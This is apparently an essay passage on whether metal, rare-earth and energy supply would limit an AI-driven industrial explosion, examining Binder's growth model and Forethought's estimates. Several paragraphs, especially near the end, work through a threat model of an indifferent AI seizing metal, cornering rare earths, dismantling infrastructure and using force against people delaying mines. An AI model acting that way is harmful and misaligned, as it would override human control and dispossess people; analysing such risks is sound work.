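Metal output could plausibly double every year only if machines could build more machines without human workers. Several writers call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, industrial output could then double every few years or even months. The paper argues that a lack of materials would not stop this growth early on, because people have used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper, carbon, aluminium and silicon, and valuable minerals have hardly ever run out.

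On Binder's figures, people have already mined about an eighth of all the copper that was ever in usable deposits, which is more than a "tiny" share. The historical argument is also weak, because past economies grew by only a few per cent a year. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, accepts that resource limits have never capped economic output, but points out that nothing else has either, since output is still growing.

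Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates the speed from government tables of what each American industry buys from every other. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. For an economy that made only one good, the calculation would be

*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *k*

where *g* is the growth rate, *a* the share of output that goes into making more output, *d* the share that replaces worn-out machines, and *k* the capital needed for each unit of yearly output. If *a* is 0.5, *d* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.5, then *g* is 0.8 a year and the economy doubles in about ten months. Binder does the same for about 400 industries at once. With full automation, present methods and realistic construction delays, output doubles in nine to fourteen months if the owners reinvest everything.

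More expensive metal hardly changes this result, because mining is only about 1% of output. In the one-good example, tripling the cost of mining would raise *a* by 0.02 and delay each doubling by about two weeks. Binder finds a similarly small effect for metals. Energy matters more. An economy five times as large could not get enough oil, and switching entirely to solar power and batteries would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45.

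The calculation is convincing for iron and copper but much less so for dysprosium. The tables measure purchases in dollars and group rare earths with iron, gold and silver, so they cannot show whether robot production has stopped for lack of a few grams of one metal. A cheap material can be essential, as yttrium showed. The calculation also leaves out most of the 14 years it now takes to open a mine, because its assumed delays are for construction, at about six months for a building.

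In Binder's model of the transition, in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the planner can demolish existing buildings and machines and reuse their parts. This speeds up the first doubling of energy output by a few months at most, because most of the surplus is in housing and shops, which are of little use in a factory. Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the industries that make machinery can't expand any faster. But the model requires people to go on consuming as much as they do today. An AI that didn't care about people could also strip power stations and factories that are left intact in the model, and might gain more.

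The final limit on growth on Earth might be waste heat rather than metal. Forethought estimates that human energy use equals about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, and calculates that fusion plants producing half as much power as that sunlight would warm the Earth by tens of degrees. Energy use that doubled every year would reach this level in about twelve years, long before the rare earths in ordinary rock ran out, and the heat would then endanger people far more than a shortage of magnets would.

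### Whether new supply would come in time

The period in which an AI would be strong enough to seize metal but still short of it depends mainly on how quickly machines replace people. Cotra forecasts that self-sufficient AI could arrive within ten years, which is less time than it takes on average to open a mine after discovering a deposit. Most of the ore would therefore have to come from mines that are already operating or well into development. New refineries could help significantly, because ten years is long enough for several rounds of construction. Lee's forecast of about 50 years would leave time to build all the mines and refineries needed.

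Binder's model suggests roughly when magnets would run short. With full automation and factories running day and night, there are about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. The first 20 million would need 40,000 to 90,000 tonnes of magnets, at most about a quarter of one year's world output. Hundreds of millions would need more than a year's output, and much of that demand would come within a year or two. An AI would therefore have about four years of warning. That is enough time to build separation plants and magnet factories if it started at once and had the ore, but too little to open most new mines under present rules.

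A superintelligence facing an early shortage could buy materials instead of seizing them. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers at first, making physical goods more expensive before they become cheap. Forethought suggests that whoever leads in AI might secure rare earths through exclusive contracts before others saw their importance. An AI that did this could legally leave carmakers without magnets for several years.

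If two AIs were at war, as in Christiano's exception, almost none of these remedies would come in time. A refinery that takes two years to build wouldn't help in a war that lasts weeks, and neither would a new kind of magnet if the factory to make it still had to be built.

An AI with no such rival could end its shortage sooner by using force against the people delaying its mines. Permits and lawsuits cause much of the delay in opening a mine, and an AI strong enough to ignore them might open a well-explored deposit within a year or two. It would then have less need to take anyone's refined copper. But it would have taken the land around the mine from people like the tribes in Arizona, who have spent years in court trying to keep theirs.
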